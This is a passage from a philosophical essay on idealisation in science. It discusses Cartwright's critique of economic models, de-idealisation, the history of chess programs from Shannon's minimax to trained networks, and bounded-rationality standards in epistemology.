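A Nash bargain is a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. Here it splits the output evenly if both sides have equal bargaining power, so an employer earns 1 from a worker with full skills and y from one who has lost some of them.

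The past enters through the older workers. At the start of each period there are 2L workers, half of them young and fully skilled. A fraction f<sub>t−1</sub> of the older half worked in the previous period and kept their skills, and the rest did not. Employers cannot choose whom they meet, so they expect the average profit from this mixture. If they keep opening jobs until the expected profit only just covers the cost, the number of jobs J<sub>t</sub> is:

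J<sub>t</sub> = kL f<sub>t</sub> [1 + y + (1 − y) f<sub>t−1</sub>]

Multiplying out the bracket gives a term with the product f<sub>t</sub> × f<sub>t−1</sub>, which causes the persistence. The number of jobs determines how easily workers find one, so f<sub>t</sub> depends on f<sub>t−1</sub>. If workers keep their skills, y is 1, the product drops out and f<sub>t</sub> no longer depends on f<sub>t−1</sub>.

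Some invented numbers show the size of effect this can have. Let opening a job cost 0.4, and let y be 0.2, so that workers who lose their skills produce a fifth as much as before. Let the number of meetings be the number of jobs times the number of workers, divided by their sum. A worker's chance of finding a job and a job's chance of finding a worker then add up to 1. Now suppose that something temporarily cuts the probability of finding a job to 0.10:

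| | With skill loss | Without skill loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| During the shock | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One period later | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Two periods later | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Three periods later | 0.49 | 0.60 |

One period after the shock, 50 of every 100 workers are young, 5 are older and kept their skills, and 45 are older and lost them. An employer's average profit from a hire is therefore 0.64. The employer needs a 62.5% chance of filling a job to cover its cost of 0.4, which leaves each worker with a 37.5% chance of finding a job.

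### Why Cartwright calls it fine-tuning

Pissarides derives only the direction of the effect, not its size, and Cartwright points out how much structure he needs even for that. In the first version of the model, he has the product f<sub>t</sub> × f<sub>t−1</sub> enter through the number of jobs. In the next version it cannot enter that way, so he has to describe how workers search so that it enters there. According to Cartwright, his other versions also depend on this product, and she calls this "hyperfine-tuning".

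We can check how fine the tuning is by changing one assumption at a time in the example above. If the long-term unemployed give up looking for work, employers meet only workers with full skills, and anyone still looking has a 0.60 chance of a job as soon as the shock is over. Workers still lose skills, but the persistence that Pissarides set out to explain disappears. Total employment still recovers slowly because fewer people are looking for work, but this is a different mechanism.

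The formula for meetings matters much less. With any formula that satisfies the conditions in the table, a job must fill more often to cover its cost when the pool of workers is less skilled. Employers therefore open fewer jobs, and workers find them less easily. So one of the sixteen assumptions is crucial and another is fairly harmless, but a reader cannot tell which is which from the length of Cartwright's list. Her objection is strongest where someone can show that the result fails without a particular assumption.

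### Abstract and everyday concepts

Cartwright doesn't think economists are careless. She traces the problem to the concepts they use, and compares them with those of physics.

Force is an abstract concept with exact logical connections to other concepts, as in F = ma. But physicists can work out the force only when they can describe the situation by one of a small number of standard models, such as two compact masses a certain distance apart, or a charge moving through a uniform magnetic field. Quantum mechanics also relies on a small number of models. Cartwright takes four basic ones from Albert Messiah's standard textbook and adds the kinetic energy of moving particles. The accepted theory of low-temperature superconductors needed only these and one new model, for particles in a repeating pattern of forces. The predictions are extremely precise, but only for situations that physicists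 can represent in this way.

Many economic concepts, such as employment and skill, are ordinary ones that apply almost everywhere, but hardly anything follows from them by logic alone. Knowing that unemployed people lose skills does not let anyone deduce what employers will do next year. Economists want to deduce their conclusions, so they have to invent circumstances in which a conclusion follows, which takes a lot of structure. They would also like the circumstances not to matter, since they hope to learn about skill loss in general. In the Oxford lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) quoted a description of the discipline in which economists must derive people's behaviour from strict maximisation theory and may not argue from examples.

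The contrast is a little too neat. Knuuttila and Morgan describe utility as one of the most abstract concepts in economics, and expected utility theory connects it exactly with preference and probability. In this respect it resembles force. The formula for expected utility applies to a real person only after someone has specified the outcomes, their probabilities and their values, much as F = ma applies only after someone has specified the forces. Theories of ideal agents can therefore have both problems, since their central concepts need a further model before they apply to anything, and that model may contain a lot of special structure.

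### McMullin and gradual correction

McMullin wrote his 1985 defence of idealisation partly in reply to Cartwright's first book. According to Luo and Chua, his target was her view that explanation has little to do with truth. He argued that scientists can justify a false assumption by gradually adding back what it left out, as astronomers did after Newton. He also thought they should derive the corrections from theory, not just fit them to the data. He therefore distrusted the methods physicists once used to remove infinite quantities from quantum field theory, which gave excellent predictions but had no theoretical justification at the time.

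This requirement limits how far McMullin's defence helps economists. Sommerfeld could add relativity to Bohr's atom because Einstein's theory already specified how particles move at high speeds. Economists have no comparable theory for turning Pissarides's two-period workers into people with forty-year careers. An economist can build a model with longer careers, but she must decide how quickly skills decay, whether people can relearn them and which workers compete for the same jobs. Any of these choices might determine the result.

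### Robustness and credible worlds

Another defence is to derive the same conclusion from several models. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists do this when they refine a theoretical model, because they are examining whether its results still hold when they change particular assumptions. If models with different false assumptions all lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions.

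This answers Cartwright's objection, provided that the models are different in the relevant way. Pissarides relaxed the assumption that all workers search in the same way and still obtained persistence, which is some evidence that the assumption wasn't responsible for it. But if all his versions depend on the product of two successive probabilities, their agreement cannot show that persistence would occur without that product. A conclusion that holds across more models can also be vaguer. In the example where the long-term unemployed stop searching, the claim that skill loss delays the recovery of employment still holds, but the more exact claim about the probability of finding a job does not.

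The economist Robert Sugden offered a different defence in a 2000 paper, *Credible Worlds*. He argued that a model such as Akerlof's car market describes an imaginary world that could be real, given what we know about how things work. The economist then reasons from that world to the real one by analogy, as someone who has studied housing in several cities might make a guess about another. On this view such models don't isolate a single cause, and the economist doesn't need to separate the cause from the rest of the model, because she compares whole worlds.

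Sugden's account describes well how people respond to a good economic model. But it replaces a question about proof with one about credibility, which is hard to judge, and a credible story can be wrong. The account is also of little use for the most idealised agents, because a world whose inhabitants know every theorem of mathematics is not easy to believe in, unlike one where buyers know less about used cars than sellers do.

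### Whether modellers can undo an idealisation

McMullin's defence assumes that scientists can remove a simplification without disturbing the rest of the model. Knuuttila and Morgan deny that this is usually possible. They describe four kinds of de-idealisation (recomposing, reformulating, concretising and situating) and argue that none of them simply reverses the original simplification.

Recomposing means restoring the causes that a modeller left out, treated as negligible or held constant. These causes often interact with each other and with those already in the model, so adding one can change how the others work. Factors that are negligible separately may also matter together. The theory of the second best describes a related difficulty in economic policy, where fixing one of several market failures can make things worse.

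Reformulating means changing the mathematics. Economists often use two generations, two goods or two consumers to keep the equations manageable. Adding a third generation, of children or pensioners, makes the model more realistic but harder to solve. Other assumptions, which the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls "derivation facilitators", are there only to make a proof work. One example is the assumption that the values people place on things vary continuously rather than in steps. It is hard to say what would be more realistic, because it is doubtful that people form their valuations by drawing a number from a probability distribution in the first place.

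The other two kinds concern what a model is about. Concretising gives content to an abstract concept, as health economists did when they turned utility into the quality-adjusted life year, a measure on which 0 stands for death and 1 for a year in full health. Situating adapts a model to a particular place or topic. When economists applied the supply-and-demand diagram to labour, for instance, they came to describe some people as "voluntarily" unemployed, meaning they preferred leisure to work at the going wage. This idea was new and contentious, and nobody had removed it from an earlier, more detailed model.

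Knuuttila and Morgan reject the idea of reversal mainly because modellers often begin with something simple instead of simplifying the full complexity of the world. In those cases, there is no detailed original to go back to.

Knuuttila and Morgan's example of an ideal agent shows why this matters. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an "economic man" with perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. Making him more realistic takes more than removing some of his knowledge. Knight distinguished risk, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty, to which they cannot, so there is more than one kind of ignorance to restore. He also later remarked that his economic man was really a slot machine, without intelligence or the power to reason. Someone who knows everything never has to work anything out, so a modeller who makes him ignorant must also supply a way of reasoning, which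 Knuuttila and Morgan call a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

### Luo and Chua's defence of partial checks

Luo and Chua reply that piecemeal checks against something more realistic are enough to justify an idealised model for a limited purpose, and they describe several kinds of check.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions with two constants, a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up:

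(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

If a and b are zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. The two corrections are small when the pressure is low and the temperature is high, so physicists can trust the simpler law in those conditions. The van der Waals equation is also inaccurate, since it treats molecules as hard spheres, but it is accurate enough to check the simpler law against.

Sometimes there is no constant to adjust. The first mathematical models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the singularity at the centre, where the theory breaks down, was only a product of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved theorems that derived singularities without it. Mathematicians eventually showed that one condition of those theorems, the existence of surfaces from which light cannot escape outwards, can arise from quite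 general starting points. Luo and Chua acknowledge that the newer theorems define a singularity differently, so the check relies on a similarity between concepts rather than a calculation that converges.

A third kind of check uses measurements. Physicists took Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom seriously mainly because of successes such as its close match with the measured Rydberg constant. Further corrections brought its predictions for hydrogen closer to the measurements. But discrepancies remained for other atoms and effects after many refinements, and physicists had given up on the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory even before Erwin Schrödinger published a better one. They still use the simple model as a first approximation for hydrogen.

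The partial checks showed physicists where they could rely on the Bohr model and where they could not. But Sommerfeld's refinements changed only the shape of the electron's orbit and the mechanics that governed it. They kept the assumption that the electron has an orbit, which later physicists had to abandon. Checking a model against close variants does not test an assumption that they all share. Robustness analysis of Pissarides's model faces the same difficulty.

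Much of this dispute is about how much "de-idealisation" should require. Knuuttila and Morgan deny that scientists can return to a full description, and Luo and Chua never claim that they can. The two pairs still disagree about how often partial checks are available. All of Luo and Chua's detailed cases come from physics, where measurements are precise and researchers can often vary one assumption at a time. Luo and Chua accept that even in physics some assumptions are too entangled to vary separately. Knuuttila and Morgan's doubts carry more weight for models of people and institutions.

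### A test for theorems about ideal agents

Cartwright's objection suggests a way to examine any theorem about an ideal agent. The theorist lists the assumptions and marks the feature that the theorem is supposed to be about, which in Pissarides's model is that y is less than 1. The theorist then replaces some of the other assumptions with reasonable alternatives and checks whether the conclusion still follows. If replacing an assumption breaks the conclusion, the result should state that assumption as a condition.

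In the betting argument, an agent whose credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1.05 pays $105 for two tickets that together return $100. The feature under study is that the credences sum to more than 1, but the argument also assumes that the agent values each ticket separately and will buy any ticket at that value. An agent with the same credences might notice that the pair is worth exactly $100, refuse to pay $105 for it, and lose nothing. The guaranteed loss therefore depends on that assumption. It still follows that the agent values the two tickets at more separately than together, and some defenders of the argument say that this inconsistency was always the point.

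Unlimited computing power can be either kind of assumption. A theorist may use it to set aside mistakes in calculation and find out what conclusion the evidence supports. The assumption then works like the smoothness of Galileo's plane. But if the proof requires the agent to complete an infinite calculation, the result may not apply even approximately to a machine that has to stop.

A theorem can pass this test and still be a poor guide to real agents, because the tendency it identifies may not be stable. This is Northcott's (2021) main criticism of Cartwright's own view in *Economic theory and empirical science*. He considers idealisation a "red herring" and thinks a theory should be judged by whether it leads to empirical success. In physics, electric repulsion works the same way inside and outside the laboratory, so physicists can rely on it even when other forces mask it. Northcott thinks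 few causes in economics are this stable. In one well-known study, a rise in the minimum wage increased employment, but economists did not conclude that such rises always have a tendency to do so.

Northcott's main evidence concerns a theory of ideal agents. Between 1994 and 1996 the US government held seven auctions of radio frequencies, which raised $20 billion, more than anyone in government or the industry had expected. The press called this a triumph for game theory, the study of how rational agents behave when their choices affect one another. Drawing on earlier case studies, Northcott argues that game theory supplied useful initial ideas but not the design, which ran to more than 130 pages of rules. When the designers tested possible rules on people in laboratories, they found price bubbles that the theory had not predicted. Each rule's effect also depended on the other rules and on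 how the designers applied it, so they had to test every set of rules as a whole. In 2000 the Swiss government, with much the same theory available, sold four licences for about a fifteenth of what it had expected, after the four bidders colluded.

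## Chess from exhaustive search to learned play

Chess theorists know that their model matches the real game because the rules specify everything that can happen in it, whereas economists can rarely be sure that a model economy resembles a real one. The theory of perfect chess needs only one idealisation, a player with unlimited computing power, so the history of chess programs shows fairly clearly what happens when people have to give up that idealisation.

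### Poe's case against a chess machine

In 1769 Baron Kempelen built the Turk, a figure seated at a large box that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the *Southern Literary Messenger* in April 1836 that somebody must be operating it. He was right that a person was hiding inside, but some of his reasons were poor.

Poe's essay, reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Wheels and levers can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move does, and the opponent is free to do anything. Poe concluded that only a mind could play chess, and he thought this could be demonstrated mathematically.

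Poe confused the course of a game with the choice of a move. A machine cannot foresee its opponent's move, but it can wait for it and then calculate a reply by a fixed rule. The website History of Information suggests that Poe had noticed a real limitation of Babbage's first machine, which could not use the result of one step to decide what to do next. Babbage later designed this ability into his Analytical Engine.

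Poe also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. He thought a real machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game could easily be extended to let it win every game. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called this a non sequitur. Yet Shannon's method shows that Poe was nearly right about the principle. A machine that calculates three moves ahead would play perfectly if it could calculate to the end of the game, but Poe was wrong to assume that this extension would be easy.

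### The game tree

Shannon took from game theory the result that, because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play correctly. A machine could find out which by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. Every sequence ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make the game a draw.

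It works backwards by the minimax rule, which assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Shannon illustrated this with three moves for White and three replies to each. Here is a tree of the same shape with invented scores, where higher numbers are better for White:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
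| B | −2, +5, 0 | −2 |
| C | +6, −1, +4 | −1 |

Black would choose the lowest score in each row, so White should choose the row whose lowest score is highest. That row is A, even though B and C offer better outcomes if Black makes a mistake.

The procedure is complete and simple, but nobody can carry it out. Shannon estimated that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine examining a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

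Some games can be played perfectly by a simple rule, without exhaustive search. In Nim, players take matches from several piles. If you write the size of each pile in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, as with piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that used such a rule to play Nim perfectly. Shannon doubted that anyone would find a similar shortcut for chess, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

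### Shannon's two practical strategies

Shannon proposed instead to stop the search early and estimate who was winning. He wrote an evaluation function that gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a rook ahead but Black has two extra pawns and ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 2 − 1 = +2.

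In Shannon's "type A" strategy, the machine examines every line to a fixed depth, evaluates the final positions and applies minimax. At three moves for each side, it must evaluate about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a million per second. The machine would also play badly, because it might stop searching in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the evaluation is wrong by nine points.

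Shannon's "type B" strategy addresses both faults. The machine follows a line until the position is quiet, with no check and no piece under obvious threat, but never for more than about ten moves. A second function selects the moves worth examining, giving high scores to checks and captures. Shannon based the strategy partly on human play. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one considered only 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move.

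None of these additions comes from the ideal solution. A player who could search the whole tree would not need the value of a rook or the idea of a quiet position. Shannon imagined a game between two such "mental giants", who look at the pieces for a moment before one resigns or they agree to a draw. For them the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate next move, but other players find it much easier to win when a queen ahead than when a pawn ahead, and an evaluation function has to reflect that difference. Shannon took his piece values from chess players, who had learned them from experience.

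### Alpha-beta pruning and Deep Blue

One later improvement did come from studying the tree itself. Suppose a machine has examined A in the table above and found that it guarantees White +1. Black's first reply to B gives −2, so B is already worse than A and the machine can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +6, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −1 and rules it out. The machine has examined six of the nine positions and chosen the same move as before. If it had tried Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five.

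This is alpha-beta pruning, which researchers had described by the late 1950s. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, give a formula from Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore for the fewest final positions that such a search must examine. If there are w moves at each turn and the search covers an even number d of plies, where a ply is one move by one player, the minimum is:

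2 × w<sup>d/2</sup> − 1

For the small tree above, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. In chess, with about 35 moves at each turn, a full search of six plies ends in 1,838,265,625 positions, while the best possible pruned search examines 85,749 of them and gives the same result. With pruning this good, a machine can search twelve plies for about twice the work of an unpruned six-ply search.

The saving depends on trying good moves first, and in the worst case nothing is saved. A program therefore needs a rough estimate of which moves are best before it searches. Plaat and colleagues tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions that the programs had searched deeply and could prune, the first move they tried was enough to rule out searching the rest more than nine times in ten. Programs also save work by detecting when different orders of moves lead to the same position. At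 nine plies, this reduced the smallest possible chess tree to about a quarter of its size.

In 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It combined deep search with an evaluation function its designers wrote by hand. IBM also built special chips for it, much like the "chess organ" that Shannon had wanted in place of a computer's arithmetic unit but thought too expensive.

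Increasing the search depth in chess is something like moving along the series of smoother and smoother ice rinks. Programs generally play better as they search more deeply, and the series ends in perfect play. But even the best possible pruning would leave about 2 × 10⁶⁰ lines in a forty-move game, and programmers have completed the backward calculation only for endings with about seven pieces or fewer. In the rest of the game, a program's strength depends heavily on parts that the ideal solution doesn't have.

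### Learned play

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested adding a program to adjust the evaluation function based on the results of games, but no method he had considered seemed practical. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, does roughly what he suggested. It plays against itself and uses the games to train a neural network that estimates who will win from a position and suggests which moves are worth considering. The network therefore serves as both functions in Shannon's type B strategy. AlphaZero uses these estimates in a Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps extending the lines that look most promising instead of examining every move to a fixed depth.

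Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, investigated how well a network could play without search. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a program that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of continuous calculation. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the estimates. The resulting program plays the legal move that the transformer scores highest.

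The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Against other programs on Lichess its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with these ratings:

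| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds for each position | – | 2935 |

The programs differ in their training and in the information they receive, so comparisons between rows are rough. Comparisons within a row are more reliable, and they show that search adds more than 400 rating points to a good network. A player with that advantage would expect to take over 90% of the points in a match.

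The transformer also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Its training data scored every position with a forced checkmate at 100%, so it might play one move from one winning plan and the next from another. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked those scores with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed them, played Stockfish's choice among the five. The transformer's games on Lichess therefore involved some search.

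A perfect evaluation function would not have this fault, even though it has only three values. A player who always keeps a forced win must eventually win, because the fifty-move rule prevents the game from continuing indefinitely. "Play any winning move" is therefore a sound rule for an ideal player, but a poor one if the player's judgements are slightly wrong.

### The strongest programs in 2025 and 2026

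The strongest programs still search. In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions for the program's alpha-beta search, and they later improved the network with help from the Leela team. By version 17, Stockfish had won the main league of the leading engine championship nine times in a row. In the developers' own tests, Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, was up to 20 rating points stronger than its predecessor. Of the two 2026 releases, Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

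Much of Shannon's scheme therefore remains in use. Stockfish still searches a tree, evaluates unfinished positions and applies minimax to the results. The main change is that a trained evaluation function has replaced the hand-written one. Exhaustive search to the end of the game is practical only in the simplest endings, though it still defines correct play in every other position.

### Does the unbounded solution have to come first?

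An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends looking for such solutions first in AI alignment as well, and uses Poe and Shannon as his example. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* accepts that a practical solution may still be 47 years away when an unbounded one is found. But it argues that people who cannot state a program that would work in principle are confused about what the task involves, and that if they cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power, they cannot solve it with less.

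This last claim is true, because a program that runs on an ordinary computer would also run on an unlimited one. If a problem has no solution on an unlimited computer, it has none on an ordinary one either. But we can't infer from this which solution to look for first. Similarly, anyone who can run a marathon in four hours can run one with no time limit, but doesn't need to have run a slower one first.

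Image recognition is a counterexample to the stronger claim that the unbounded solution must be found or understood first. Nobody has written down a rule that defines, in terms of pixels, which photographs show a cat, but engineers have used labelled photographs to train networks that recognise cats. Such a network is an unbounded solution only in the trivial sense that it would also run on a bigger computer, and it worked before anyone could explain how. The counterexample still holds if the ideal solution is taken to be a perfect method of learning from examples rather than a definition of a cat, because engineers could train useful networks without first working out what a perfect learner would do.

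Chess offers some evidence against a strict order. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king by following explicit rules, without searching the whole game. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained mainly to predict text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a rating of 1755 against other programs, without a built-in search. This is not a clean test, because its training text may well have included games and analysis by programs that do search. The transformer is even less independent of search, since it learned from Stockfish's.

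Arbital's point about confusion is more persuasive. If a programmer plans to have a machine play the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" but cannot say how even an unlimited computer would work out goodness, she has named the problem without specifying it. Shannon's tree gives an unlimited computer a way to work out the best move, which shows that choosing a move can be a calculation, something Poe had missed.

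Chess also supports the modest claim that solving the ideal case first saves work, because programmers have reused so much of the ideal solution. The support is limited, since Shannon presented the ideal and practical methods in the same paper and no rival group had to work without the ideal one. He thought a program that could recognise typical positions, as masters do, would be much more efficient, but writing one would have required a formidable analysis of the game. Trained networks now do something like this recognition.

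### Ngo's objection to minimax

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that a bounded player should consider that the opponent may know things the player doesn't, and that minimax leaves this out. If a strong opponent makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should suspect a trap.

For example, suppose that White can calculate only a few moves ahead and Black leaves a queen where White can take it. White's search puts the capture at +9. But White knows that opponents this strong offer a queen in about 20 games out of 1,000, by mistake in 5 of them and as a trap in the other 15. If falling into the trap costs 10 points, the expected value of taking the queen is:

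0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5.25

White should not take the queen, or should at least think longer first. Against a beginner who makes 95 such mistakes for every 5 traps, the same capture is worth about +8. The search gives +9 in both cases, so White can distinguish them only by inferring from Black's move how likely it is to be a trap.

Ngo suggests evaluating a position on the assumption that the opponent chose to enter it, much as a share dealer should allow that a buyer may know something the dealer doesn't. He doesn't yet know how to calculate this in general. A queen sacrifice is more suspicious from a player who had other good moves than from one who was already losing, so the calculation has to include the moves the opponent rejected.

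Ngo accepts that a player who had searched the whole tree would learn nothing about the position from the opponent's choices. His objection therefore doesn't challenge minimax as an account of a position's value under perfect play. But it does show that a shallow minimax search differs from a full one in more than accuracy. The shallow search treats its estimates as facts, and a bounded player needs some way to doubt them.

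Unlimited computing power would still leave a difficulty, because minimax maximises the result a player can guarantee rather than the result she should expect. In the small tree above, A guarantees +1. But if Black chooses replies at random, A averages +2 and C averages +3, so an expected utility maximiser who knew this would play C. She would need a model of her opponent to know how Black chooses, and the game tree doesn't contain one.

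The best programs seem to lose little by assuming that their opponents will reply well. Stockfish wins tournaments with a search that makes this assumption, probably because its opponents rarely see much that it has missed. The assumption does more harm to a player who starts at a disadvantage. LeelaPieceOdds is designed to beat people after giving up a piece or more at the start. It should lose from these positions against perfect play, so it has to steer towards positions where people make mistakes. Its designers face the difficulty that arose with Knight's economic man. Once the players no longer know everything, a theory of good play also has to explain how they should reason about what the others know.

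## Human reasoners who cannot be ideal

Nobody expects a chess player to search the whole game tree, and a theory of perfect play explains little about how people choose their moves. Everyday beliefs and choices are a harder case, because many philosophers and psychologists say that people approximate an ideal reasoner. They may mean that the ideal is the right standard for judging people, or that people's minds roughly carry out the ideal reasoner's calculations.

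### Small worlds and limited minds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but the same book limits where the theory applies. Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the one about crossing bridges when you come to them. A person who took the first to its limit would list everything that might ever happen and every plan open to her, then choose one plan for the rest of her life. A person who prefers the second deals with a few matters at a time. Savage thought that nobody could follow the first proverb strictly, even to plan a picnic or play chess, so he meant his theory for "small worlds", in which someone has already cut the possibilities down to a short list.

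In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg give six outcomes, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs, and she can assign each a utility. The list omits everything else that might matter, such as a guest who is allergic to eggs. Savage's axioms don't specify which details the cook can safely omit.

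The economist Herbert Simon started from people's limits instead. In 1955 he described a way of choosing that he later called satisficing, in which a person decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that qualifies. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She looks at hotels one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. She doesn't have to list every hotel or decide how much more she would pay to be a mile closer.

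Satisficing is a heuristic, a rule that uses only part of the available information or draws only some of the conclusions it supports. It can go wrong, for example if the traveller rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away and then pays $149 for a barely adequate one. Simon judged behaviour by the deliberation that led to it, so if satisficing was a sensible way to search, the booking was rational too. Thorstad prefers to judge the search and the booking separately. On this view, the traveller searched sensibly but booked the wrong room. This seems the better description, since she would probably change the booking if someone showed her both rooms. It also means that expected utility could be the right standard for her choice even if she should not use it to choose.

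Thorstad (2023) recalls in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that Simon also compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. The traveller's rule works well in a city with many similar hotels and badly in one where a few are much better value than the rest. A heuristic's failure in a laboratory experiment is therefore weak evidence against it, unless people normally use it in similar conditions.

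### Carr's defence of the ideal standard

*Why Ideal Epistemology?*, by the philosopher Jennifer Carr, defends theories of perfectly rational believers against the charges that they change the subject, demand the impossible and serve no purpose.

The first objection is that we ordinarily call many people rational, but nobody meets the ideal standard, so the theory must be about something else. Carr replies with the shared ranking from the library example, in which the borrower who could not return her books on time still had to return them the next day. Similarly, a believer ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some of it, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Only the second of these judgements takes her bad memory as given.

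The objection that ideal norms demand the impossible assumes that "ought" implies "can". Carr thinks this principle is weak when applied to belief. People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and proof doesn't change their minds. In an obvious sense they cannot believe otherwise, but their belief is still irrational. Anyone who keeps the principle has to decide which inabilities count as excuses. We excuse people for failing to see a remote consequence of the axioms of arithmetic, but not for prejudice or for overrating their own driving. Both kinds of failing are common and people can reduce both with effort, so Carr doubts there is a principled line between them.

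Carr gives an example of a valid inference that people would reject. An imaginary mathematician, Fictional Lagrange, looks at the axioms of arithmetic and concludes at once that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. The inference cannot go wrong, because the theorem follows from the axioms, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. Carr explains this reaction by our need to trust one another. People with limited minds have to agree on a small stock of rules that they can recognise and check, and they could have agreed on a different stock. She concludes that ordinary standards are partly conventional, and that the second-best way to reason need not be the one closest to the best.

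This leads to Carr's answer to the third charge. Amartya Sen pointed out that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking is free of convention, so anyone who wants to know what makes a belief fundamentally good has to study the top. That gives philosophers a reason to study the ideal, but if convention settles much of the order lower down, even a complete description of the ideal won't help anyone judge which of two imperfect ways of reasoning is better.

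Thorstad denies that standards for limited people have to be conventional. A theorist could require people to reason in whatever way gives them the most accurate beliefs they can manage, and that standard doesn't depend on social agreement. Hughes develops a standard of this kind in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, where a belief is rational only if you can form it reliably. Suppose a large body of evidence makes rain in Paris next Wednesday exactly 0.67745 likely. On this standard, an ideal agent should believe exactly that, but an ordinary person who can only work out that the figure is between 0.5 and 0.8 should believe that instead. It would be a mistake for this person to copy the ideal agent's precision, because anything more exact than the range would be a guess.

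### Dutch books and degrees of incoherence

If people always fall short of the ideal, it matters whether getting closer to it is an improvement. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that it can be, at least for coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability.

Her argument uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, like the two tickets in the earlier example, which cost $105 and returned exactly $100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the usual reasoning is that people ought to have coherent credences because incoherent ones make such a set of bets acceptable to them. Money pumps are a similar argument about preferences.

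Theorists can also use the loss to measure incoherence, but they have to divide it by some measure of the stakes, because tickets ten times as large make the loss ten times as large. Staffel (2015) compares several measures in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* and favours one based on Dutch book losses, along with a matching one based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

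In her later book, *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel uses such measures to explain why less incoherence is better. As Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, summarises it, there is always some adjustment towards coherence that is certain to make incoherent credences more accurate and less exposed to Dutch books. Some invented numbers show how this works. Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the differences between the credences and those values:

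| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss on two $100 tickets | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | $20 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | $10 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
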